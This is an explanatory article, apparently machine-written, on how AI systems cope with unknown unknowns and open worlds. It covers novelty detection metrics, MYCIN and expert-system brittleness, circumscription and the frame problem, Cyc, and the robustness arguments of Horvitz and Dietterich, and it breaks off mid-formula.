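# Open-world AI and unknown unknowns: how systems can cope with what their training left out

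## What are unknown unknowns, and what makes a world open?

In artificial intelligence, an unknown unknown is an aspect of the world that a system's model does not represent at all. A known unknown is something uncertain that the system does represent and can reason about, for example with a probability. A world is open when new kinds of objects, events or rules can appear after the designers have finished the system. Roads, hospitals and photo-sharing sites are all open, and a system that works there will eventually meet something that its training left out. Researchers study how a system can notice such things, how people can find the mistakes it makes without any sign of doubt, and how to respond in each case.

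A classifier for stream insects illustrates the problem. Biologists monitor the health of freshwater streams through their insects, and *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes a computer vision system that Dietterich's group at Oregon State University built to identify these insects from photographs. The group trained it on images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, but the nets that collect the insects also bring up leaves, twigs, worms and other bugs. Given a photograph of a twig, the classifier returns the name of an insect because it has no other possible output.

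The photographs, labeled with their correct names, are the training data. Each of the 54 groups is a class. The model is the rule that the program derived from the photographs; more broadly, a system's model is whatever representation of the world it uses. This kind of training divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions, one per class, so every image falls into one of them, whatever it shows.

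Along with the name, the classifier reports a confidence between 0 and 1. In the usual design the confidences for all the classes add up to 1, so each is relative to the other listed classes. A confidence of 0.95 in one kind of stonefly means that this class scores far above the other 53, but the image may still look little like any of the 54. An anomaly score measures how unlike the training data an input appears. Whoever runs the system chooses a threshold, and when the anomaly score exceeds it, the system raises an alarm and abstains, either declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

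For this classifier, a twig is a novel-class item, and a specimen from one of the 54 groups is a known-class item. Telling them apart is called open-category detection or open-set recognition. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) survey this problem and four related ones (anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution detection). They criticise the five areas for developing in isolation despite a shared aim. That isolation probably explains much of the field's inconsistent vocabulary.

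### The closed-world assumption

A fixed list of classes is one form of the closed-world assumption, an older idea from database logic. Reiter (1977) described its original form in *On Closed World Data Bases*. If a program cannot prove a basic statement of fact from the database, it takes the statement to be false. For example, an airline database lists the flights that exist, so if it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a user concludes that the flight does not connect the two cities. Under the open-world assumption, whether it connects them would remain unknown.

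Another of Reiter's examples shows why the closed-world assumption is useful. A database lists four of the 12 possible pairings between four teachers and three students. Teachers a and b are listed with student B, and teachers c and d are not. If someone asks who does not teach B, closed-world reasoning gives the natural answer, c and d. Open-world reasoning returns nobody, because nothing in the database proves that a particular teacher does not teach B. Fixing this would require entering the eight negative facts as well, and in a realistic database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones. Reiter thought the assumption was warranted in most applications, but he made clear that it requires that "there are no gaps in our knowledge".

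He also showed that the rule can produce a contradiction. Suppose, to make his abstract example concrete, that a database records that a part comes from one of two suppliers but not which one. This is a known unknown, which the rule cannot represent. The program cannot prove that the part comes from the first supplier, nor that it comes from the second, so the rule makes both statements false, which contradicts the record.

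The insect classifier's assumption is closer to what Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, listed separately as domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist. Machine learning researchers use "closed world" loosely for the whole family of assumptions that everything relevant is already on the system's list. Some give the term a stronger meaning. Yang and colleagues, for example, define it as the assumption that the data a system meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data, which excludes both new classes and old classes under new conditions.

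A world is open to the extent that such assumptions fail. Yang and colleagues describe a program that separates hot dogs from everything else. "Everything else" is a very large unknown space that includes steaks, rice, cats and dogs, but the program's builders normally assume that it will be given only realistic photographs, never sketches. A factory inspection system may face less variety if it monitors a single set of assembly lines for one product. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) lists unknown failure modes and novel behaviours as forms of novelty alongside new categories.

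### Known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The scheme is best known in the words of Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) opens by quoting them. Applied to a computer system, the scheme sorts aspects of the world by how the system's model treats them.

The position of the pieces on a chessboard is a known known. A chess program has the location of every piece and all the rules. The best move may still be uncertain, but Dietterich points out that this uncertainty comes from unfinished computation, and a deeper search can resolve it without new information.

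A patient's illness is a known unknown for a diagnostic program. The program has the symptoms and test results but cannot observe the disease. It has a list of diseases, so it can assign a probability to each and revise the probabilities when another result arrives.

A disease missing from the program's list is an unknown unknown. If a patient has it, the program will divide its probabilities among the listed diseases, and further tests will only shift them from one wrong answer to another. The twig is likewise an unknown unknown for the insect classifier.

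Whether something is an unknown unknown depends on the system, so it can be one for a program even when the program's designers know about it. Twigs are an example. Any biologist recognises a twig, and Dietterich's group realised before deployment that twigs would turn up in the samples. They could solve that problem by adding a class for twigs, but this would not help with the next item that nobody had photographed.

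*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) formalizes the idea for agents that learn by trial and reward. The world has a set of possible states, S, and the agent is initially aware of only some of them, S₀. If an action takes the agent into a state outside its aware set, it becomes aware of that state. After each episode of exploration, the new aware set, Sₜ₊₁, consists of the previous set, Sₜ, and all the states visited in that episode. The unknown unknowns at any time are the states in S that are not in the aware set.

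### Two meanings of one phrase

Papers on machine learning use "unknown unknown" in different senses. Dietterich means the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. Attenberg and colleagues mean cases in which a model is confident of its answer and wrong. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) also uses the term for confident errors, and defines known unknowns as cases in which the model errs with low confidence.

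A classifier can make confident errors even when its training data includes every class it will encounter. Lakkaraju and colleagues imagine a classifier trained only on images of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these images, so the classifier may learn to rely on it and ignore whiskers and noses. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

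An input can also be an unknown unknown for Dietterich but a known unknown for Lakkaraju and colleagues. Dietterich observes that images of novel items sometimes fall near the boundaries between the classifier's regions, where its confidence is low. Suppose the classifier labels a twig as a stonefly with a confidence of 0.3. Dietterich would call the twig an unknown unknown because it lies wholly outside the model, while Lakkaraju and colleagues would call it a known unknown because the classifier's confidence is low.

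An unknown unknown can be both something a model leaves out and a confident error. Attenberg and colleagues discuss a firm whose model scores web pages for hate speech so that advertisers can avoid it. Pages expressing hatred of dwarves or of data miners do exist, but they are rarer than pages expressing racial hatred. If the builders never considered some rare kind of hate speech, the model may pass it as harmless with full confidence.

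A perfect detector of novel classes would miss the white dog, because dogs are a known class, and the classifier would still label it a cat. A search limited to high-confidence answers would skip the twig, which scored 0.3. The two problems therefore need different tools, and it helps to give them different names. "Blind spot", a term used in several of these papers, suits a kind of input that a model gets wrong with high confidence. "Unknown unknown" can then keep Dietterich's meaning.

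The line between the two meanings is not always clear. Lakkaraju and colleagues trace confident errors to incompleteness in the model, and one could say that their imaginary classifier left out white dogs. Dietterich distinguishes places where a model is explicitly incorrect from aspects of the world that it omits, but which description fits the white dog depends on how finely one divides the world into kinds. Writers also shift between the two meanings. Bansal and Weld (2018) cite both in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, but they describe Dietterich's as referring to errors caused by unmodelled aspects of the world, whereas his definition refers to the aspects themselves.

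*LORD*, a paper on open-set recognition by Koch, Riess and Köhler, uses the terms in yet another way. A "known unknown class" consists of background examples that are in the training data but belong to none of the classes of interest, and an "unknown unknown class" is absent from training altogether. If the insect classifier's training set had included twigs as background, twigs would be a known unknown class and worms an unknown unknown class.

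### New classes, new conditions and altered inputs

A new class is one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two axes of shift. Semantic shift introduces a concept that was absent from training, such as the first bicycle a vision system encounters, which it should flag as unknown. Covariate shift changes the inputs while the categories stay familiar, as when the same system is used at night, and its performance could well drop. Both shifts can occur together, as when the first bicycle appears at night.

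*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a more exact definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the probability of each class given the input, P(y | x), does not. A new camera or different lighting would cause covariate shift in the insect photographs, because the images would look different but each would still show an insect from one of the 54 groups. A wet year that brought more mayflies and fewer stoneflies would instead change the proportions of the classes, which researchers call label shift.

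The distinction affects what a system should do. Under covariate shift, the correct class is still one the model knows, and researchers mostly test whether the model can identify it. The white dog, a familiar class in an unfamiliar colour, therefore calls for a better classifier rather than a warning that the input is unknown. When the class itself is new, every label the model can choose is wrong, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the model should make no prediction.

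Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make a model fail, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Yang and colleagues file them under covariate shift because the alteration does not change the true class. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey that relates adversarial examples to unfamiliar data in general, also uses a semantic and a covariate branch. Adversarial examples are harder to predict than unfamiliar inputs that occur naturally, such as twigs in a stream. A few net samples give a fair idea of how many twigs to expect, but an attacker chooses inputs for their effect, so past data are a poor guide to the next attack.

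If "unknown unknown" means any confident error, it includes errors caused by deliberate attacks. Google's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) applies the phrase to machine-generated optical illusions that fool image classifiers. But the contest it describes calls for unmanipulated images, on the grounds that real examples better show how a model fails in daily use.

### Counting the errors

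A detector of novel classes can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a novel-class item, or it can raise an alarm over a known-class item. Suppose that a laboratory photographs 1,000 items from a stream, of which 900 belong to the 54 groups and 100 do not, and that at the chosen threshold the detector gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel-class items | 80 | 20 | 100 |
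| Known-class items | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The detection rate is the share of novel-class items that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of known-class items that the detector wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses.

None of these rates gives the chance that a particular alarm is genuine, because that also depends on how common novel-class items are. In the table, 80 of the 170 alarms are genuine, a little under half. If the stream had contained only 10 novel-class items and the same 900 insects, the same rates would have produced 8 genuine alarms and 90 false ones.

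Since the rates depend on the threshold, researchers often report a figure that covers all thresholds. They plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and measure the area under it, the AUROC. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen novel-class item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen known-class item, with ties counting one half. For example, if three known-class items score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two novel-class items score 0.5 and 0.9, the novel-class item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

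The AUROC does not reflect how rare novel-class items are, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that it is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. The AUROC also includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Koch and colleagues, whose examples include face recognition, also report how many known-class items their systems classify correctly at thresholds that let through at most 10% of the unknown ones. They call that 10% a "false positive rate" because they count an accepted face as a positive; in the table's terms, it is a miss rate. Yang and colleagues also treat normal items as the positives, so anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which group each paper counts as positive. The AUROC is the same either way, as long as the score is reversed to match.

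## Why did expert systems fail outside their own subject?

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, written as explicit rules, to a narrow task such as choosing an antibiotic. Expert systems flourished in the 1970s and 1980s. Their builders interviewed specialists and typed the rules in by hand, whereas the insect classifier derived its rule from labeled photographs. Many of these programs did well at their intended task but tended to fail abruptly and without warning outside it, which researchers came to call brittleness.

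### How MYCIN chose a treatment

The best-known expert system is MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It had several hundred rules, each with conditions and a conclusion. One rule, slightly simplified, was that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is a *Bacteroides*.

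MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To decide which organisms the treatment should cover, it collected the rules whose conclusions named an organism and checked their conditions. If other rules could settle a condition, it tried those first. Otherwise it asked the doctor, who typed one word or a stock phrase in reply. When two rules supported the same conclusion with weights x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so weights of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. These weights, which were not probabilities, let the program continue when evidence was missing. A laboratory result that had not yet arrived was therefore a known unknown for MYCIN. Finally, it chose drugs against the most likely organisms, and it could show the doctor its reasoning.

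*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases of meningitis, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for all ten cases, using the same written summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

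| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (average of five) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

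MYCIN received the highest rating, but the best faculty member was only two ratings behind, so the result shows that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, not better. In the three cases where its treatment lacked majority support, MYCIN had prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half of the raters wanted a second drug.

Every patient in the study had meningitis, a disease that MYCIN's builders had covered in detail, so the study could not show how the program would handle other diseases. Yu and colleagues attributed part of its success to rare diseases staying in its rules once someone had added them. The rules did not include Legionnaires' disease, whose cause researchers identified only after MYCIN was finished.

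### What happened at the edge

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not detect their own limitations. He traced MYCIN's limitations to its ontology, the set of things it can hold information about. This ontology includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

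John McCarthy's 1984 paper "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense" gives an example involving cholera. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of untreated diarrhoea long before that. The advice is reasonable for a program that covers only which drugs kill which organisms.

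When a doctor typed the name of a bacterium that was not in MYCIN's vocabulary, the program displayed "unrecognized response", a crude form of abstention. The cholera bacterium passed that check because it was in the vocabulary, but MYCIN lacked information about the dangers of the illness itself. Those dangers were an unknown unknown for MYCIN, and a vocabulary check could not reveal them. McCarthy did not think that a doctor would follow the advice blindly. He thought the program did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some.

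Douglas Lenat spent most of his career trying to cure brittleness. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he wrote with Edward Feigenbaum in 1987, compares an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at its edge. People also do worse outside their expertise, but their performance drops more gradually because they can fall back on general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try basic electronics, and after that can try switching the circuit off and on or hitting it.

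Most of the well-known examples of brittleness are inventions. In the 1987 paper, a program for skin diseases "might decide" that an old car with reddish spots has measles. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006) retold the story as a dialogue about a 1969 Chevrolet. They also described a system that approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed 20 years in the same job, which could well have happened, but they named no system in either case. In a lecture, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat said, apparently as a joke, that MYCIN would diagnose a broken bicycle with a kind of meningitis. McCarthy presented the cholera case as MYCIN's actual behaviour but printed no transcript.

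These stories are therefore weak evidence of how often expert systems failed in use. The systems' design is better evidence. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that systems like MYCIN represent knowledge for a single task but often do not specify the limits of that knowledge. A program without those limits cannot check whether a case falls within its subject.

### The conditions that nobody lists

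In his lecture, Lenat described what happens when maintainers repair a rule by adding its missing conditions. His example was a simple one: if the doctor asks whether a patient has some symptom or history, and the patient says yes, then conclude that the patient has it. Sooner or later the rule produces a wrong diagnosis because a patient has lied, perhaps about insanity in the family, so the maintainer adds "unless it is something the patient could lie about". Further failures lead to more exceptions. Few of them have anything to do with medicine, which is why the specialists never mentioned them.

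McCarthy had already named this difficulty the qualification problem in *Circumscription*: nobody can list all the conditions an action needs to succeed. A rowboat will take someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if they are unbroken and fit each other, and so on. In the most familiar example, turning the key starts a car if there is fuel in the tank, charge in the battery, and no potato in the tailpipe. Even a complete list would be of little use, since a program would have to verify every item before it could conclude that the car will start. Dietterich returned to the problem decades later in his argument about robustness.

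Its counterpart, the ramification problem, concerns an action's effects. Driving a car across town also moves the engine, the spare tyre, the coat on the back seat and any potato in the tailpipe. Nobody can write all such effects into the description of driving. The frame problem is the need to state what an action leaves unchanged, such as the colour of the car.

### Circumscription

McCarthy's remedy was to have the program assume that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. Take two cars, A and B, and four statements:

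1. If someone turns a car's key and the car is not abnormal, the car starts. In symbols, Turned(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Starts(x).
2. A car with a potato in its tailpipe is abnormal.
3. Someone has turned the keys of both A and B.
4. B has a potato in its tailpipe.

In ordinary logic it does not follow that A starts, because nothing in the list proves that A is normal. Circumscription takes the situations in which all four statements hold and keeps those where the set of abnormal cars is as small as possible, meaning that no car could be removed from it. B has to be in the set and A does not, so the smallest set is {B} and A starts. If someone then finds a potato in A's tailpipe, the smallest set becomes {A, B} and the program withdraws its conclusion. A logic is called non-monotonic if a new fact can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

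Circumscription also avoids the contradiction that Reiter found in the closed-world assumption. If a part is known to come from at least one of two suppliers, circumscription considers only the smallest possibilities, those in which a single supplier provides the part, and concludes that exactly one of the two does.

The word "abnormal" covers causes that nobody listed, but it does not help the program detect them before a failure. If there is a potato in A's tailpipe and nobody has reported it, the program still concludes that A will start. If A then fails to start, statement 1 implies that A is abnormal, even if nobody ever listed the cause.

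### The Yale shooting problem

*Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1986) extended circumscription to the frame problem. The new default was that every fact persists through every action. Every change counts as an abnormality, and circumscription keeps the set of abnormalities as small as the facts allow. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale then found a very small example where this goes wrong.

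A man called Fred is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots at him. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting a loaded gun kills Fred. The commonsense conclusion is that Fred dies. In that history, the gun stays loaded during the wait, and the only abnormality after the loading is that Fred stops being alive. In a second history, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no known reason, and Fred survives. The unloading is the only abnormality after the loading in this history. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so circumscription allows both histories and doesn't establish that Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott showed that other non-monotonic logics of the time had the same problem.

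Yoav Shoham and others proposed an early repair, which was to prefer histories in which abnormal changes happen as late as possible. Fred's death comes after the wait, so the program now gives the right answer. But this preference fails when a program has to explain something that has already happened. Henry Kautz imagined a driver who parks a car and finds it gone two days later. The preference implies that the car vanished just before the driver came back, although the theft could have happened at any time.

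Later repairs reasoned about causes. Vladimir Lifschitz minimised what the actions cause rather than what changes, and since waiting causes nothing, the gun stays loaded. Reiter, who proposed the closed-world assumption, gave each changeable fact one complete rule. If only loading and unloading affect the gun, the rule is that the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. This solves Fred's case without minimising. But it assumes that the rule lists everything that can load or unload a gun, which is a closed-world assumption about causes. If a bystander removes the bullets in a way the rule omits, the program will conclude that the gun is still loaded.

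Programs also needed information about causes to work out an action's indirect effects. Fangzhen Lin's example was a suitcase that springs open whenever both of its latches are up. Suppose one latch is up and someone lifts the other. If the rule is written only as a constraint, the suitcase could open, or the first latch could drop and the suitcase could stay shut. To rule out the second outcome, a programmer has to specify that the raised latches cause the suitcase to open. Researchers found workable treatments of both problems for small, fully described worlds, but they still relied on a person to write the description.

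### Cyc

Lenat's answer was to describe as much of the world as possible. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to write down the common sense that adults share. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that people cope with the unexpected by drawing on ever more general knowledge, and that programs could do the same if they had it. The staff took articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and asked what a reader must already know to understand each sentence. In one passage, Napoleon died and Wellington was saddened by the news. To infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon, a program needs to be told that people live for one continuous stretch of time and that only the living can be sad.

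Lenat's lecture shows how a program could use such knowledge to find ways its rules might fail. A person entering the rule about patients' answers also tells the program that asking is a kind of communication. Higher levels of the hierarchy contain general constraints, such as that the listener understands the speaker and that the speaker wants to convey the truth. By negating each constraint, the program produced about half a dozen ways the rule could fail, including that the patient lied or the doctor misunderstood. Constraints further up gave less likely failures, for example that the doctor was not really a doctor. This method systematically turns some unknown unknowns into known ones, but only where someone has entered the relevant constraints.

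Like circumscription, Cyc treats most of its statements as true by default. It weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. It also keeps statements in separate contexts, so "vampires exist" can be true in the context of fiction without being true elsewhere.

In 1987 Lenat expected the job to take about a decade, 200 person-years of work and $50 million, after which Cyc would learn faster by reading than by hand entry. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million hand-written statements after 100 person-years, and said the project was nearing the point where machine reading could take over. A prototype could check personnel records and flag an employee whose hiring date came before his birth, an error much like the one in the 18-year-old's loan application. Most of the other uses he described had not yet begun. In 2006 Panton and colleagues, who worked at Lenat's company, wrote that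 people still had to craft Cyc's general knowledge by hand.

Cyc did go into commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that lets doctors search for patients in ordinary language and shows the reasoning behind each match. Another version found a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Cyc inferred that they knew each other, a step that few financial programs would have included. These examples come from the company selling Cyc, though, and no one tested Cyc's common sense in a public blind trial like MYCIN's.

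Copeland, in *CYC*, called the project the severest test yet of the hypothesis that a machine can be intelligent by manipulating symbols. Critics point out that Cyc's 30 million or so statements cost about $200 million and took about 2,000 person-years, ten times the labour Lenat had predicted, and that it never reached the stage he forecast of learning rapidly by reading. They add that its known commercial uses depend largely on conventional expert-system methods, so it is hard to tell how much its common-sense knowledge contributed. Large language models later took the opposite route and absorbed a great deal of everyday knowledge from text.

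### From rules to learned classifiers

Lenat thought newer AI had inherited the problem, and wrote in a later Cognitive World column, *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough*, that AI still had a brittleness bottleneck to break. Learned classifiers share at least one limit with expert systems, which is that they can give only the answers built into them. MYCIN could recommend only the treatments in its rules, and the insect classifier can answer only with one of its 54 groups. A good score on cases from within the subject, whether ten meningitis patients or a set of insect photographs, doesn't show how either system behaves outside it.

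MYCIN received words from a doctor, who already knew that the case was a human patient and could ignore absurd advice. The insect classifier receives pixels, often with nobody in between, and it has no equivalent of "unrecognized response" because every photograph of the right size is a valid input. However, a photograph of a twig contains evidence that the twig is not an insect, and an anomaly score can use that evidence. The answers in the Chevrolet story offer none, because a child with measles might also have reddish-brown spots, no more on the trunk than elsewhere. Even a perfect anomaly detector working on those answers would fail to flag the car.

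Expert systems and neural networks also differ in how they are repaired. When MYCIN gave bad advice, its builders could list the rules it had used, find the faulty one and add an exception. A neural network spreads what it has learned over many thousands or millions of numbers, so a mistake can rarely be traced to one of them. Its builders usually have to collect new examples and retrain it, which can make it fail on inputs it used to get right.

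## What did the two AAAI presidents argue?

Brittleness began as a complaint about expert systems. Two presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, later described it as a permanent condition of all AI: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research in 2008 and Thomas Dietterich in 2016. Both argued that any system's model of the world will be incomplete and that researchers must design for this. Horvitz relied mainly on probability, while Dietterich also looked for methods to handle what a probability model leaves out.

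### A simple reasoner in a complex world

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) started from the premise that a program is a relatively simple reasoner in a complex, always changing world, so there will be gaps in what it senses, represents and infers. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had studied this condition, which he called bounded rationality. Horvitz's slides list three things such an agent can know only in part: preferences, the state of the world and the outcomes of its actions.

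Horvitz used "open world" more broadly than logicians do, for systems designed on the assumption that their representations are incomplete and with some way to cope with that. A flight database that returns "unknown" when it has no entry meets the logicians' definition, but it wouldn't meet Horvitz's if it had no way to allow for kinds of transport its designers left out.

Horvitz's main tool was probability. His slides advise researchers to "push unknown & unrepresented details into probabilities and propagate". One slide shows a network of five variables for a car: the battery, the fuel, the fuel gauge, whether the engine turns over and whether the car starts. The network stores the probability that the car starts when it has fuel and the engine turns over. If that probability is 0.99, the remaining 0.01 covers the potato in the tailpipe and every other cause that nobody listed. The network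 therefore gives these causes a combined probability without naming them, whereas circumscription assumed there were none until the facts required one.

This works as long as the unlisted causes are about as common in use as they were in the data used to estimate the number. If a prankster puts a potato in every tailpipe on a street, the network will still predict that 99 cars in 100 will start. It has no variable that links one car's failure to the next, so even after ten failures in a row, its forecast for the eleventh car will be the same.

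Time is limited too, so a program has to decide how long to keep computing. Horvitz proposed that it estimate the expected value of further computation and compare this with the loss from delay. In his medical example, a patient may be in respiratory failure. More computation narrows the bounds on the probabilities, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. Once waiting for a more exact answer would do more harm than good, the program should recommend treatment immediately.

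He also described a "framing problem", the problem of deciding which objects, relationships and goals belong in the model of a decision. One approach was to build a small model for each case. For example, a knowledge base holds general rules about people, ages and blood pressure. When the program is given Tom's blood pressure of 144/90, it selects the rules that apply to Tom and assembles a probability network for him alone. Brian Milch and colleagues developed another approach, a probability model that allows for unknown objects and so does not need the domain closure assumption that the model already lists every individual. In both approaches, a person still has to specify in advance what kinds of things there can be.

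Horvitz presented much of the rest as open challenges. He wanted systems to model their own competence and limits, represent anomaly and surprise, and learn new objects and goals from noisy experience. He also wanted them to use idle time to prepare for future problems, and sometimes to give up an immediate benefit in order to learn, for example by taking up a person's time to ask for a label.

### The systems that Horvitz showed

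The largest system in the address was ClearFlow, which predicted traffic speeds and planned routes. Its developers had data from about 20,000 trips, covering about 300,000 km over four and a half years. By April 2008 the service was running in 72 North American cities, and every few minutes it assigned a speed to each of about 60 million streets. ClearFlow operated in changing conditions, but the speed of traffic on a listed street is a known unknown. The system is therefore good evidence that probabilistic methods work at scale, but it provides little evidence about how they handle new kinds of events.

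An automated reception system came closer to the broader aim. It decided when to pass a person on to human staff, taking into account how well its speech recognition was working and how busy the staff were. This is a form of abstention whose threshold depends on circumstances, so a program might hand over more cases on a quiet day than on a busy one, even if its own performance is the same.

Horvitz's example of a failure was Sandstorm, a driverless vehicle in the 2004 desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It got stuck, and its wheels spun until they smoked. He used the example to contrast a closed-world model with an open-world one that includes anomaly and surprise. He also praised a contest in which robots had to search an unfamiliar building for a list of objects, including an electric iron and a particular bar of marzipan chocolate, using the web to learn what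 they looked like.

### Dietterich's case for robustness

Dietterich gave his address shortly after the death of Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, and adapted its title from an essay that Minsky wrote in 1959. His argument has four steps:

1. People are starting to use AI where mistakes can kill or cause catastrophic damage.
2. Nobody can build a complete model of the world.
3. A complete model would be undesirable even if someone could build it.
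4. Every system will therefore act on an incomplete and partly incorrect model, and systems in high-stakes uses must be robust to this.

For the first step, Dietterich pointed to rapid progress. The share of words that Google's speech recognition got wrong fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015. On a standard test with 1,000 classes of object, the share of images whose correct class was not among a system's five best guesses fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. Results like these were encouraging companies and governments to plan driverless cars, surgical robots, automated trading, AI control of power grids and autonomous weapons. Dietterich thought the technology was not yet robust enough for any of these uses, and favoured a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

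The second step rests on the qualification and ramification problems that McCarthy and others had identified decades earlier. The third comes from the theory of machine learning, which he summarised in a rough formula:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

By this formula, a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate, so a model of everything would need an enormous amount. Dietterich (2017) concluded in *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a later version of the talk: "We must deliberately oversimplify our models!"

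The formula is the weakest part of the argument. It leaves out the errors a model makes because it is too simple to fit the data. It is also a poor guide to modern neural networks, which often generalise well even when they have far more parameters than training examples. But the conclusion does not depend on the formula. If nobody can build a complete model, systems will have to act without one, whether or not one would be desirable.

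Dietterich listed five things that a high-stakes system must withstand: operators' mistakes, badly specified goals, cyberattacks, possible errors in its model of the world, and that model's inevitable omissions. As an example of a badly specified goal, a passenger might tell a driverless car to reach the airport as soon as possible, and the car might take this literally, breaking laws and injuring pedestrians. Dietterich concentrated on the model's errors and omissions, especially the omissions, because they would remain even if engineers solved everything else.

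### Three periods of AI

Dietterich divided the history of AI into three periods. From 1958 to 1984, researchers studied known knowns, such as chess and theorem proving. From 1980 "to the present", they studied known unknowns, using probability to reason about hidden variables such as diseases. He believed that the third period, the study of unknown unknowns, had now begun.

His dates overlap by four years at the first boundary, and since the second period has no end, the third runs alongside it. Some earlier work also doesn't fit the periods. MYCIN weighed uncertain evidence in the 1970s, during the period of known knowns. McCarthy's circumscription and Lenat's Cyc, both begun before 1985, were attempts to deal with what a program's builders had failed to list. The scheme describes shifts in what most researchers worked on, and its third period was as much a call for research as an observation.

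### Optimising against an adversary

Dietterich then collected eight ideas from the research literature, four for known unknowns and four for unknown unknowns. The first four are all attempts to make optimisation safer. Optimisation means searching for the option that scores best on some objective. Dietterich considered it fragile because the best option often lies at the edge of what the model permits, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

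His first idea, robust optimisation, treats the uncertain quantities as if an adversary chose them. Suppose a lorry can carry 2,000 kg, and its crates are listed at 100 kg each but may weigh up to 125 kg. A planner who trusts the listed weight loads 20 crates, while one who assumes every crate is as heavy as possible loads 16. The second plan is safe but wasteful, since it is unlikely that every crate will be overweight.

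The remedy is to give the adversary a budget. If the excess over all the crates can be at most 100 kg, the planner can load 19, because 19 × 100 + 100 = 2,000. In general, the planner picks the option whose worst result within the budget is best. Repeating the calculation with different budgets shows how much performance the planner gives up for each degree of safety. When the objective and the constraints are linear, the problem remains easy to solve.

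Regularisation, which nearly all machine learning uses, turns out in at least one case to be the same thing. A flexible model can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. To prevent this, the training procedure minimises

Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖h‖

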